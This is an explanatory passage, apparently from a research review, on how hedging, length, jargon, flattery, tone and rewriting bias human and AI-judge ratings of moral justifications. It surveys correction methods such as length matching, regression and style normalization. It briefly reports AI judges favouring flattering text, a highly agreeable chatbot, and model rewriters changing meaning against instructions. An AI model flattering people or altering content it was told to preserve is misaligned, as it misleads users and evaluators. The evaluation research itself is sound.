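Another experiment helps explain why plain text does so well. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. For each question, they saw only the beginning of Marvin's reply and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and just as often when it was plain. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

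A plain statement already sounds confident. "It was permissible for Mara to break her promise" may have much the same effect on a reader as "It was unquestionably permissible". If so, hedging affects ratings, but adding "unquestionably" to an unhedged statement does little to raise them.

### Hedged answers and model judges

Language-model judges can penalize hedges even more. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds expressions of certainty or doubt to existing answers. In one part, the judge receives a factual question, the reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and decides whether the chatbot's answer is correct. The table shows how often five judges accepted GPT-4 answers that humans had already confirmed were correct.

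| Judge | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Four of the five judges accepted hedged answers least often, though the penalty ranged from 3 to 47 points. Confident wording didn't raise acceptance for any judge, and it slightly lowered it for most. Zhou and colleagues found the same order in the reward model, with plain answers first, confident ones second and hedged ones last.

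The effect depended on the task and the judge. When judges had to pick the correct answer from two, hedging only the correct one lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3%, a much smaller drop than in the table. Llama 3 8B's accuracy still fell from 77.0% to 46.8%. In a more realistic comparison, where each answer could be right or wrong, Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o's answers over GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. Hedges had barely affected the same judge when it had a reference answer to compare with.

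That last result is the most worrying for moral justifications, which have no reference answer. However, some of the added phrases express much more doubt than "probably". One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and another expresses doubt about whether 53 is the first prime number after 50, which would be odd for a competent writer. A judge could reasonably mark down needless doubt even if the answer is correct.

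The researchers also tested nine people, who marked plain or confident answers with 87.3% accuracy and hedged answers with 87.0% accuracy. This is consistent with the dislike of hedges in preference data, because the nine people only had to say whether an answer matched the reference, and someone can recognize a hedged answer as correct while still preferring a plain one.

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues tested the effect of signs of authority by adding fake references to chatbot answers. They found that the references could sway some model judges. A judge that can't look up a source has to take it on trust or ignore it. Human readers are often in the same position, as with the invented sources in the COVID-19 articles.

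All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. The newer judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested reversed GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for padding, and may also treat hedges differently. The 2025 rewriting experiment by Tripathi and colleagues only partly updates this evidence, because its main result combines assertiveness with wordiness and flattery, and its judges were also from 2024. It is therefore unknown how much a judge from 2026 would penalize "probably permissible".

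### Jargon, flattery and vagueness

In a larger experiment, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues compared models' preferences with people's on the same edited texts (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025). For each of five features common in chatbot answers, they had GPT-4o write 100 pairs of texts, with more of the feature in the first version and less in the second. GPT-4o produced the second version by rewriting the first, a technique from Reber and colleagues that ensures both texts show signs of rewriting. Four reward models, three language-model judges and three people chose between the versions in each pair.

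| Feature added | Reward models chose the edited text | People chose the edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60% | 34% |
| Lists and structure | about 90% | about as often |
| Jargon | 48% | 21% |
| Flattery | slightly less often than people | about 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |

The models' choices matched people's on structure but not on most of the other features. Across all five features, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority in an average of 39.4% of cases, rising to more than 50% for jargon and vagueness.

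The reward models' choices gave no useful indication of which jargon people would tolerate. The models chose the jargon-filled version slightly less than half the time. Given how often the models and the people each chose jargon, they would have disagreed on roughly 49% of pairs even if their choices had been unrelated, and they actually disagreed at least that often.

The reward models responded to flattery much as people did, but the language-model judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time. A researcher who replaces human raters with such a judge could therefore overestimate how much people value being told they are right. This is a practical risk with models as agreeable as ChatGPT-5.5 was in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues.

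#### Where the preferences came from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, compared with 21% in the edited pairs.

The comparison is rough because the people and questions differed, but it fits Lin and colleagues' distinction between natural and isolated effects. Technical words usually come with technical knowledge, which people like. When an editor adds the words alone, people mostly dislike them, as Oppenheimer's readers did. A reward model trained on the natural pairs can't easily separate the effect of the words from the effect of the knowledge. In moral writing, "prima facie duty" may likewise appear in a good argument without making it good.

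The researchers then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer contained the unwanted feature. This reduced the conflict with people by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. The 3-point improvement for length was well within the margin of error. For structure and flattery, the conflict rose by 4 to 5 points, also within the margin, because the models had not been overvaluing those features. Average scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. So targeting a known bias this way can work, but applying the correction where there is no bias may make matters worse.

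#### Vague claims and hedged claims

Vagueness and hedging are different, so the result for vagueness shouldn't be read as evidence about hedging. "Mara should act with integrity and consider everyone's needs" is vague but contains no hedge, while "Mara probably owed Tom a phone call before nine" is hedged but quite specific. GPT-4o wrote the vague versions under instructions to touch on many aspects of a topic without giving detail on any of them.

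A vague answer makes different claims from a specific one, so vagueness in this sense isn't a surface feature. In the researchers' printed example, the vague version also has a list of short headings, while the specific one has paragraphs. Reward models strongly prefer lists, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure. The researchers also made the human choices on vagueness themselves, because the questions were about their own field of language processing, and they knew the hypothesis when they chose.

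The pairs edited for length have a similar weakness. In the published example, some of the text added to a sentence about the benefits of exercise is new information, namely a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of stress hormones.

Even so, the result for vagueness could matter for moral advice. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, GPT-4's abstract advice on the beach and Confederate site dilemmas put readers off. If model judges rate broad, uncommitted claims higher than people do, they might have favored that advice.

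### Tone in moral advice

One experiment from 2026 did vary a chatbot's tone before it gave moral advice. Zhang and Zhao's *Not Warm or Cold, but Appropriate*, published in Computers in Human Behavior, tested 447 people from an online panel in China, most of them young, urban and university-educated. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, describes the procedure:

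1. Each participant chatted with a scripted bot about stress for 20 turns, or about six minutes. The bot was either warm, with expressions of care and emojis, or competent, meaning formal, logical and focused on the task.
2. The participant read a moral dilemma, which involved either a life-or-death decision or a lesser harm.
3. The bot gave a prepared answer. It either accepted harm to one person for the sake of a greater good or refused to cause harm on principle.
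4. The participant rated the bot's capacity for moral choice, its capacity for moral feeling, and its trustworthiness.

Tone alone had little effect on whether people saw the bot as capable of moral choice or moral feeling, but its effect depended on the stakes. When the stakes were low, people tended to see more moral feeling in the warm bot and to trust it more. When lives were at risk, they saw more moral capacity and feeling in the competent bot, especially if it recommended sacrificing one person to save more people.

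This evidence is a reason not to assume that one tone is always better. A formal, logical answer might be rated higher for its tone in a comparison about life-and-death cases and lower in one about broken promises. The evidence also lends some support to the idea that GPT-4's style suited the graver cases in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. Dolan gives no effect sizes, and the two tones, two levels of severity and two recommendations make eight combinations, with about 56 people in each if the groups were equal. Competence is also different from confidence, since a formal adviser can say "the evidence is uncertain" and a warm one can say "you absolutely did the right thing, my friend". Participants rated the bot after a long chat about their own stress, so their ratings reflect their impression of its character as well as the justification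 it gave.

Impressions of character seem to go together with moral ratings. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, asked 758 people to imagine taking moral dilemmas to a chatbot. Those who saw chatbots as more intelligent or more likeable tended to see them as more moral. A confident tone or a learned citation could therefore raise a moral rating by making the author look clever. But the survey measured everything at once, without varying anything, so people who think highly of chatbots may just have given high marks on every question.

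None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of hedging in a moral justification. Zhang and Zhao varied warmth and competence, EMBER used factual answers and instructions, and Durik and colleagues studied persuasive arguments by people. Any estimate of how a hedge such as "probably permissible" affects ratings has to be extrapolated from those studies. Hedging could have the opposite effect on moral questions, because a reader with a hard moral problem, unlike one who wants the capital of Mauritania, may find doubt more honest and think better of a writer who admits it.

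### Whether a hedge is part of the argument

In a close case, "probably" may be part of the reasoning rather than the style. One could object that raters who react to it are reacting to content, so the penalties on hedged text are not style effects.

We can test the objection by looking at what readers lose without hedges. In a later round of Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, Marvin worded all its correct answers confidently and hedged all its wrong ones, which were half the total. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they looked the answer up themselves. Over 50 questions, a player who followed the wording perfectly would score 25. Without those cues, a player who didn't know the capitals could expect to score zero whether they relied on Marvin or looked the answers up.

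Players made the right choice 97% of the time, although the researchers had dropped the worst-performing fifth of participants. For these players, the hedges were the most useful words in Marvin's reply, because nothing else distinguished good answers from bad ones. Editing out the hedges to improve the style would have removed that information.

Players also benefited less from Marvin's wording after it had misled them. When Marvin gave five confident wrong answers early in the game, players averaged 86% in the later rounds, even though its wording was reliable again by then. Players who saw five hedged correct answers instead recovered to 98%. Misplaced confidence did lasting damage once people discovered it, as it did for the witnesses in the experiment by Tenney and colleagues.

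A hedge can be part of an answer's content, but raters don't necessarily treat it that way. If they did, they would penalize a hedge on a well-supported claim and accept one on a doubtful claim. In EMBER, Llama 3 8B didn't distinguish much between the two. Hedging lowered its acceptance of GPT-4's correct answers by 47 points and of GPT-4's wrong answers, where doubt was appropriate, by 40 points. GPT-4o's acceptance fell by 19 points for correct answers and by about 6 for wrong ones, but it had accepted few wrong answers to begin with. Rejecting a wrong answer is the right decision in this task, so a writer couldn't earn credit on the benchmark for being suitably unsure.

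A moral version of the test would need one clear case and one close one, each with a plain and a hedged justification that give the same reasons. The robbery from the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues could serve as the clear case. For the close case, one could change Mara's story so that her neighbor could have taken a taxi and Tom had nobody else to help him. Raters who treat hedges as part of the reasoning should prefer the hedged justification in the close case and the plain one in the clear case, while raters who just dislike doubt should prefer the plain one in both.

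Close cases are harder to identify without an answer key, but the text itself gives some evidence. An author might divide 100 points among the features of a case, as in the experiment by Kilov and colleagues. If the features that favor breaking the promise get 55 points, "probably permissible" accurately summarizes the weighing. If they get 95, the same hedge understates the author's own view. An unresolved fact, such as how ill the neighbor was, can also justify a hedge.

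Hedges make it hard to control for tone because they can also reflect a writer's judgment. Suppose a human writer hedges only in close cases and a model sounds certain in all of them. Deleting every hedge would make the two texts look equally certain and erase a real difference in judgment that favors the human. But if researchers leave the hedges in, raters' dislike of doubt can affect the ratings.

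A better control would distinguish hedges that carry information from those that don't. The "In my opinion" that Aharoni and colleagues deleted had begun almost all of GPT-4's answers, so readers couldn't have used it to identify which verdicts GPT-4 held less firmly. Deleting it removed little information, even if it changed the tone. A "probably" that appears only when the competing considerations are close in weight should stay, and an "unquestionably" that the reasons given don't justify could be cut, leaving a plain verdict. Somebody would still have to judge which hedges the reasons support, and two people who weigh Tom's interests differently may disagree about that too.

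## Matching length and adjusting scores statistically

When a model's justification is longer than a person's, researchers can match for length when choosing which texts to show raters, or adjust the ratings afterward to estimate what they would have been at equal length. Either method can remove a preference for padding, but it can also remove credit that a longer text earned with better reasons.

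### Word limits

A word limit is the easiest way to make texts more similar in length, but it only sets a maximum. Under a 200-word limit, one author may write 190 words and another 90. Aharoni and colleagues told GPT-4 to stay within 600 characters, and its answers were still 25% longer than the students'.

A limit can also handicap the author who normally writes more. Suppose a columnist takes 300 words to defend Mara's broken promise, answer an objection and explain what she owes Tom, while a model usually writes 120. With a limit of 150 words, the columnist has to drop the objection or the debt to Tom, while the model can write as usual. A minimum of 300 words would handicap the model instead. It might pad its answer, and most of the newer judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested would mark it down for that.

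Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the length of the reference answer and leaving the test answer unchanged. GPT-4 wrote reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and the judge compared each test answer with the reference answer from the same band. The match is loose, since a 210-word answer and a 390-word answer fall in the same band, and the researchers acknowledge that lengthening or shortening the reference answer may change its quality. The method also requires an opponent who will answer every question at five lengths, which GPT-4 will do but few newspaper columnists would.

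Terwiesch and Meincke's approach is more practical for moral advice because they adjusted GPT-4's instructions to match the average length of Appiah's advice, so they didn't have to cut anything he wrote.

### Selecting pairs of similar length

A researcher with plenty of texts can instead choose pairs of similar length. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether judges can recognize correct answers to hard questions, balances length in a related way. Each of its 350 pairs contains a correct and an incorrect answer, both by GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues had the model answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. The correct answers average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561.

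Correct and incorrect answers can have the same average length even when the two answers in each pair differ in length. For example, the correct answer could be 200 tokens longer in half the pairs and 200 tokens shorter in the other half. Matching the averages doesn't make any single comparison fair, but it is good enough for measuring a judge's accuracy, because a preference for length would help in some pairs and hurt in others.

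Answer lengths in *JudgeBench* are balanced because one model wrote both answers. Human and model justifications have different authors, so researchers comparing them have to search a larger collection for similar pairs, as Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues did with their COVID-19 articles. The texts they select may be unusual. If a model typically writes 400 words and people typically write 150, pairs matched at 250 words will include some of the model's shortest texts and some of the longest human ones. Those human texts may come from the most careful writers, in which case the comparison would underestimate the model's usual advantage.

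### Estimating the result at equal length

Regression can use all the pairs, including those with very different lengths. It adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry formula. Let L(A) and L(B) be the lengths of the two texts. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = s + k × (L(A) − L(B)) / (L(A) + L(B))

Here z is the log-odds that A wins, s is the source effect (the advantage of A's author at equal length), and k is the length coefficient. Dividing by the total length makes the difference relative, so 20 extra words matter more in a 40-word text than in a 520-word one.

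In an invented example, a model writes 500 words and a person writes 300, so the normalized length difference is 200/800, or 0.25. With a source effect of 0.35 and a length coefficient of 2.0, z is 0.35 + 2.0 × 0.25 = 0.85, and the model wins 70% of comparisons. To estimate the result at equal length, we set the length term to zero. This leaves z = 0.35 and lowers the model's win rate to about 59%, which removes more than half of its lead over an even split.

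The researcher doesn't know s or k, so they use logistic regression to find the values that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If a source wins more often as its text gets longer relative to the other text, the estimate of k will be positive.

#### AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied this idea to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. For a model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, their formula is

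z = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / SD) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The θ terms represent the overall quality of the two models. The φ term is the effect of length, and it uses the difference in length divided by its standard deviation (SD). The tanh function levels off, so each further hundred words makes less difference than the last. In the final term, γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ terms allow the two models to respond differently to difficulty. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues delete the length term and average the predicted win rates over all instructions.

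GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on whether it was asked to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. After the length adjustment, the range was only 41.9% to 51.6%. The remaining gap isn't necessarily a fault, because a concise answer may leave out something useful.

The adjustment moved models with short answers up the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models with long answers fell eight places.

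The new ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which comes from human votes. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for this improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). Arena's voters may also prefer longer answers, so closer agreement doesn't prove that the adjusted score measures quality alone.

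#### Chatbot Arena

In *Does style matter?* (August 2024), LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, adjusted its analysis of human votes for style. It added four features to its regression: length in tokens and the numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases. The table shows the estimated coefficients when the regression included all four features, length alone, or formatting alone.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
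|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length had by far the largest effect. Its coefficient can't be compared with the 2.0 in the invented example, because LMSYS rescaled each relative difference before fitting the regression. If the rescaled unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an equally good one would beat it about 56% of the time.

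A modest effect can still change rankings when scores are close. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

Arena still uses style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page, which tracks the scores, labels the text ranking of October 28, 2026 as "style control, default view", so visitors seem to see the adjusted ranking first. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes style control for a competing leaderboard. Researchers were still using AlpacaEval's adjusted win rate later in 2024, including in work on correcting reward models.

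### Correcting a reward model's scores

Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. If these reward models have learned to favor longer answers, they could be retrained on better data. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a way to correct a reward model's scores without retraining it.

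They assume that a text's score is the sum of its true quality and a bias that depends only on its length. Their simplest method has three steps:

1. Score a large collection of texts with the reward model.
2. For each text, calculate the average score of texts of similar length.
3. Subtract this local average from the text's score.

Suppose a 500-word text scores 3.2 and a 300-word text scores 2.6 (again with invented numbers). If texts of around 500 words average 2.9 and texts of around 300 words average 2.1, subtracting these averages gives corrected scores of 0.3 and 0.5. The shorter text now ranks higher because it is further above the average for its length.

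This works only if long and short texts are equally good on average, the bias changes gradually with length, and the collection has enough texts of each length. A more robust version fits a line through the scores of texts of similar length, giving more weight to those closest in length and less to outliers. It can follow gradual changes in the bias better than a plain average.

Huang and colleagues tested the robust version with 33 reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of responses, one better than the other. The average score rose by about 2.9 points, or 3.1 when they also deducted a fixed amount per character. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Five models did worse, by about one point at most.

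These gains are partly due to the makeup of RewardBench, where the shorter response is the correct choice 60% of the time, and about 90% of the time in the hardest set of chat questions. A correction that reduces a model's preference for long responses will therefore tend to raise its score, even if the corrected ratings don't reflect the responses' true quality. The average gain was highest when Huang and colleagues subtracted 1.4 times the estimated bias, as one would expect if the benchmark favors short responses.

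Training Llama 3 8B on one reward model's corrected scores, rather than its original scores, cut the average answer from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. It also raised Llama's AlpacaEval win rate from 41.8% to 51.4%, after adjusting for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

### When lengths barely overlap

Statistical adjustment requires texts of varied lengths from each source. If every model text in the earlier example had 500 words, every human text had 300, and the model won 70% of comparisons, the regression could estimate z as 0.85 but could not separate the effect of source from the effect of length. The source effect could be 0.35 with a length coefficient of 2.0, 0.85 with a coefficient of zero, or zero with a coefficient of 3.4. All three predict the same 70%, but at equal length the model would win 59%, 70% or 50% of comparisons, respectively.

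Real texts vary more than this, but the same problem arises when one source is nearly always longer. In the live-advice experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 wrote about eight times as much as the human advisors, a normalized difference of 0.78. The two probably wrote similar amounts in only a few conversations. A regression could still produce an estimate for equal length, but the estimate would depend on extrapolating a trend from texts of very unequal length.

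Even when some texts overlap in length, those texts may be unrepresentative. Dubois and colleagues created an extreme case by cutting GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were about as long as the baseline's and much better. The only full-length answers were good ones, so the regression predicted that GPT-4 would do very well at equal length. The adjustment raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the original figure.

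A simpler adjustment averages two win rates, one for cases where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for cases where it is shorter. This adjustment did much worse, and the same trick raised its score by 40.8 points. Each win rate makes up half the score, even if it is based on only a handful of answers.

### Style that nobody measured

The regression can adjust only for the features it includes, and features of style often occur together. In LMSYS's results, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the regression left out length and 0.031 when it included length, so most of the apparent effect of lists was associated with length.

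The length coefficient could be misleading for the same reason. If longer moral justifications also use more academic words and fewer colloquial hedges, the coefficient may reflect raters' reactions to the wording rather than to length. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended Arena's original list to include emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. A study of moral justifications would also need to consider hedges, citations and moral vocabulary, some of which are part of the argument.

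The source effect can also include the effects of any style features that the regression leaves out. In the invented example, the model still wins 59% of the time at equal length, and that advantage could come from better reasons, smoother prose or a more confident tone. If the model sounds calm in every text and the human writers never do, adding a measure of calmness wouldn't help, because the regression couldn't separate the effect of calmness from the effect of who wrote the text.

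### When the extra length contains reasons

A length adjustment over-corrects when it removes credit for content. Suppose the model's 500-word justifications contain two relevant reasons that the 300-word human ones lack, and that raters care only about reasons, not length. If each extra reason adds 0.25 to the log-odds, the two add 0.5, which is the amount the regression attributed to length. The adjusted win rate of 59% would then be too low as a measure of the model's reasoning.

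LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis can't separate the effect of length on votes from the effect of quality, because people voted on answers as the models wrote them. It gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer both longer and better. The researchers hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

Huang and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because it assumes that long and short texts are equally good on average. If longer moral justifications tend to be better, the local average includes some of that quality, and subtracting it removes deserved credit. Huang and colleagues note that users can choose to subtract only part of the estimated bias. But to choose the right amount, a user would have to know how much of the preference for length is deserved, which is usually what the study is meant to measure.

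Hu and colleagues provide some evidence of over-correction. They applied the AlpacaEval adjustment to answers GPT-4 wrote under different instructions. The table compares the adjusted win rates with the results against opposing answers of similar length.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | GPT-4 judge, adjusted by regression | GPT-4 judge, opponent of similar length | People, opponent of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
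| Be concise | 35.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 54.1% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 49.4% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

Before correction, the judge preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers 70.2% of the time. The regression removed their entire advantage, while matching left almost eight points of it. The regression also gave the concise answers a more favorable result than the judge or people did when comparing answers of similar length.

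Hu and colleagues compare the adjusted win rates with people's choices against the ordinary opponent, which makes the regression look worse. For the detailed, relevant and logical answers, the two differ by 17 points. But those people could see the difference in length and may have been swayed by it too. When the comparison uses people's choices between answers of similar length, the gap is 9.5 points. That still suggests over-correction, although the matched opponents may also have differed in quality.

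### Why ten pairs are too few

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions and answers from more than 120 models, whereas Aharoni and colleagues had ten pairs of moral texts. Their 286 participants made thousands of choices, but a regression on those choices would still include only ten length differences. Recruiting more people would make the estimate of each pair's win rate more precise but would not show what happens at other lengths.

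A rough calculation gives an idea of the uncertainty. Suppose the true source effect is 0.35 and the true length coefficient is 2.0, as before. Across the ten pairs, the normalized length difference averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The pairs also differ in how good their reasons are, which moves their log-odds up or down with a standard deviation of 0.5. Treating each pair's log-odds as one data point, the standard error of the source effect is

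0.5 × √(1/10 + 0.25² / (9 × 0.10²)) ≈ 0.45

The first part under the square root reflects the small number of pairs. The second, which is much larger, reflects the distance between the typical pair and a pair of equal length. Even if the estimate were exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the source effect would run from about −0.68 to 1.38, which means the model might win anywhere from 34% to 80% of comparisons at equal length. The interval for the length coefficient would run from about −1.8 to 5.8, so the study wouldn't show whether raters liked or disliked length. With 1,000 such pairs, the model's win rate at equal length would be between about 57% and 61%.

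This calculation understates the small study's problem because it includes only length. Arena's original version of style control has four style coefficients, so with it, a study with one model and one group of human writers would have to estimate five numbers from ten pairs.

Huang and colleagues seem to have had more success with small samples. Their robust correction gave fairly stable improvements even with 1% of RewardBench, or about 30 pairs. But they averaged the results over ten random samples, and they measured whether the correction made a reward model pick the better response more often. A correction can improve accuracy on average and still be far too imprecise to estimate how much of one author's advantage comes from length.

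Studies of moral justifications have used length limits and matching, as in the experiments by Aharoni and colleagues and by Terwiesch and Meincke. *MoReBench* also corrects for length, but its scores come from a checklist rather than an overall preference. It is unclear whether anyone has applied the AlpacaEval regression, Arena's style control or post-hoc reward calibration to ratings of moral justifications. For a study with only ten or twenty dilemmas, matching is safer because it doesn't require estimating the length coefficient. However, raters' preferences on so few dilemmas may not hold for other dilemmas.

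## Rewriting the texts into a common style

In style normalization, a person or a language model rewrites all the texts into one style while keeping their reasons, and new raters compare the rewritten versions. This aims to remove more stylistic differences than length matching, which leaves vocabulary and tone unchanged, or regression, which adjusts only for measured features. Rewriting can also present the model's reasons in the human's style, a combination missing from an ordinary comparison. However, the rewriter may change the argument along with the prose.

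### The four steps

1. **List the content.** For each text, write down the verdict, the reasons on each side, how the text weighs them and how certain it sounds.
2. **Rewrite the text.** Give the rewriter this list along with the original, and describe the target style or provide examples of it.
3. **Check the result.** Ask someone who hasn't seen the original to make the same list from the rewritten text. If the lists differ, correct the rewrite or discard it.
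4. **Rate again.** Show the rewritten texts to new raters in a blind comparison, and have a separate group rate the originals with the same questions.

The list for the plain defense of Mara would also record that the verdict has no hedge. A rewrite that added "probably" or omitted that there was no other driver would then fail the check, even if it sounded natural.

*Fairness or Fluency?* implements a version of the second and third steps for factual answers. To put fixed answers into a model's own style, the researchers first had the model answer the question without seeing them. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the fixed answers in the style of that response, and had to discard anything in the response that bore on which answer was right. The rewrites were checked with questions about whether the substance came only from the fixed answers, whether details such as capital letters and bold type had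 survived, and whether GPT-4.1 had invented any style of its own. A moral justification would need further questions about weights and certainty, which matter less when the content is only that a statement is incorrect.

### Whose style to use

A researcher can rewrite the human text in the model's style, the model text in the human's style, or both in a neutral style. The table illustrates these options with invented scores, including the earlier scores of 4.0 out of 7 for the human text and 5.2 for the model text.

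| | Human's style | Model's style | Neutral style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's reasons | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Model's reasons | 4.5 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Model's lead | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The model's original lead was 1.2 points. It falls to 0.4 or 0.5 when both sets of reasons are in the same style, so style accounts for most of the lead. In real results, the two figures may differ more, because style and content can interact.

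A language model can easily rewrite the human text in the model's style, but it can also improve the argument. In the robbery pair from the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4 cited the victim's right to safety and the student didn't. A rewriter that imitates GPT-4's vocabulary might add that right to the student's answer. The student's answer would then get a higher rating partly because of the added reason, and the experiment would exaggerate the effect of style.

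Rewriting the model's texts in the human style can weaken their arguments if the rewriter imitates people's brevity by leaving out parts of the reasoning. Models also have difficulty copying some features of human writing. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024), a model told to sound as human as possible gave relationship advice that was more informal and less analytic, with simpler and more common words, but it still made almost no spelling mistakes. Researchers who want spelling mistakes have to ask for them explicitly, though newer models may be better at adding them.

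Rewriting both texts into a neutral style seems fairer than rewriting only one, but a language model's neutral prose is probably closer to another model's text than to a student's. The student's text would then need more changes, giving the rewriter more chances to alter the reasons. Using two quite different target styles would help detect this problem, because the model's lead in the ratings shouldn't depend much on the style chosen.

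*Beyond the Surface* (2025) studied language-model judges' preference for their own answers by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both competing models' answers in the same style, in one case a humorous one. The self-preference score fell by 40% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (from 2.0% to 1.2%) and by about 30% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (from 8.4% to 5.9%). The researchers suggest that the answers' content may explain some of the remaining bias. Traces of the original style could also contribute, because changing a text's tone can leave its recurring phrases and the order of its points unchanged.

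### Changes to the argument

Models often change the meaning of a text even when the instructions forbid it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Leibo, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) had models use feedback from human experts to revise essays that people wrote in 2021, before language models were in wide use. The models significantly altered the meaning even when they were asked to correct only the grammar.

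The same article reports that extensive use of a language model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. This result concerns people writing with a model's help, not a model rewriting a finished text. But a rewriter with the same tendency would be a serious problem for moral justifications, because it could remove the verdict, for example by turning "Mara was right to go" into "there are strong considerations on both sides".

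Smaller changes can affect how a text expresses its author's values. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) compares asking a model to rephrase a text with asking it to correct only the syntax and grammar. In the original texts, authors who cared more about loyalty used slightly more words associated with sanctity (a correlation of 0.14). The correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 after Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 rephrased the texts, and 0.12 or 0.13 after they corrected only the syntax and grammar. These differences are small, but they suggest that a lighter edit preserves more of the author's moral language.

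In *Secret Keepers* (2024), most of the associations between authors' moral values and their wording survived rewriting by Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and those involving care for others became stronger. According to Nature Asia (2026), further research is needed to understand why models preserve some personal markers in language and weaken others. Until then, researchers can't assume that rewriting affects every kind of moral reason equally. It might preserve an appeal to compassion but blur an appeal to loyalty, which would put some authors at a disadvantage.

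These correlations describe groups of authors, so they don't show whether a particular argument lost a reason. The list in the first step is a more direct test. It is also the best way to keep a hedge that the reasons justify, because a rewriter asked for clear, direct prose will tend to remove "probably" from a close case.

Giving the rewriter fewer things to change would reduce these risks, but it would also leave more of the original style. For example, correcting a student's spelling hardly affects the argument, but it doesn't make the student sound like GPT-4. A thorough rewrite may remove nearly all the style but also lose some of the reasons. The researcher has to choose how much remaining style and how much lost reasoning to accept. Reporting results for both a light and a thorough rewrite would show how much this choice matters.

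### Shorter justifications with typos

Rewriting the texts into a common style would be a natural way to test the strong claim in the title of *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, the reply to Aharoni and colleagues published in Scientific Reports in November 2025. Its abstract summarizes the original experiment but gives no design, sample or results of its own, so the title and abstract don't show how much style contributed.

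Garcia, Qian and Palminteri rewrote moral justifications for *A moral Turing test*, published in August 2026. They used 60 scenarios of three kinds. Some had no moral stakes, such as deciding when to buy a new computer. The impersonal dilemmas involved indirect harm, such as diverting a runaway boxcar toward one person to save five. The personal dilemmas involved direct harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

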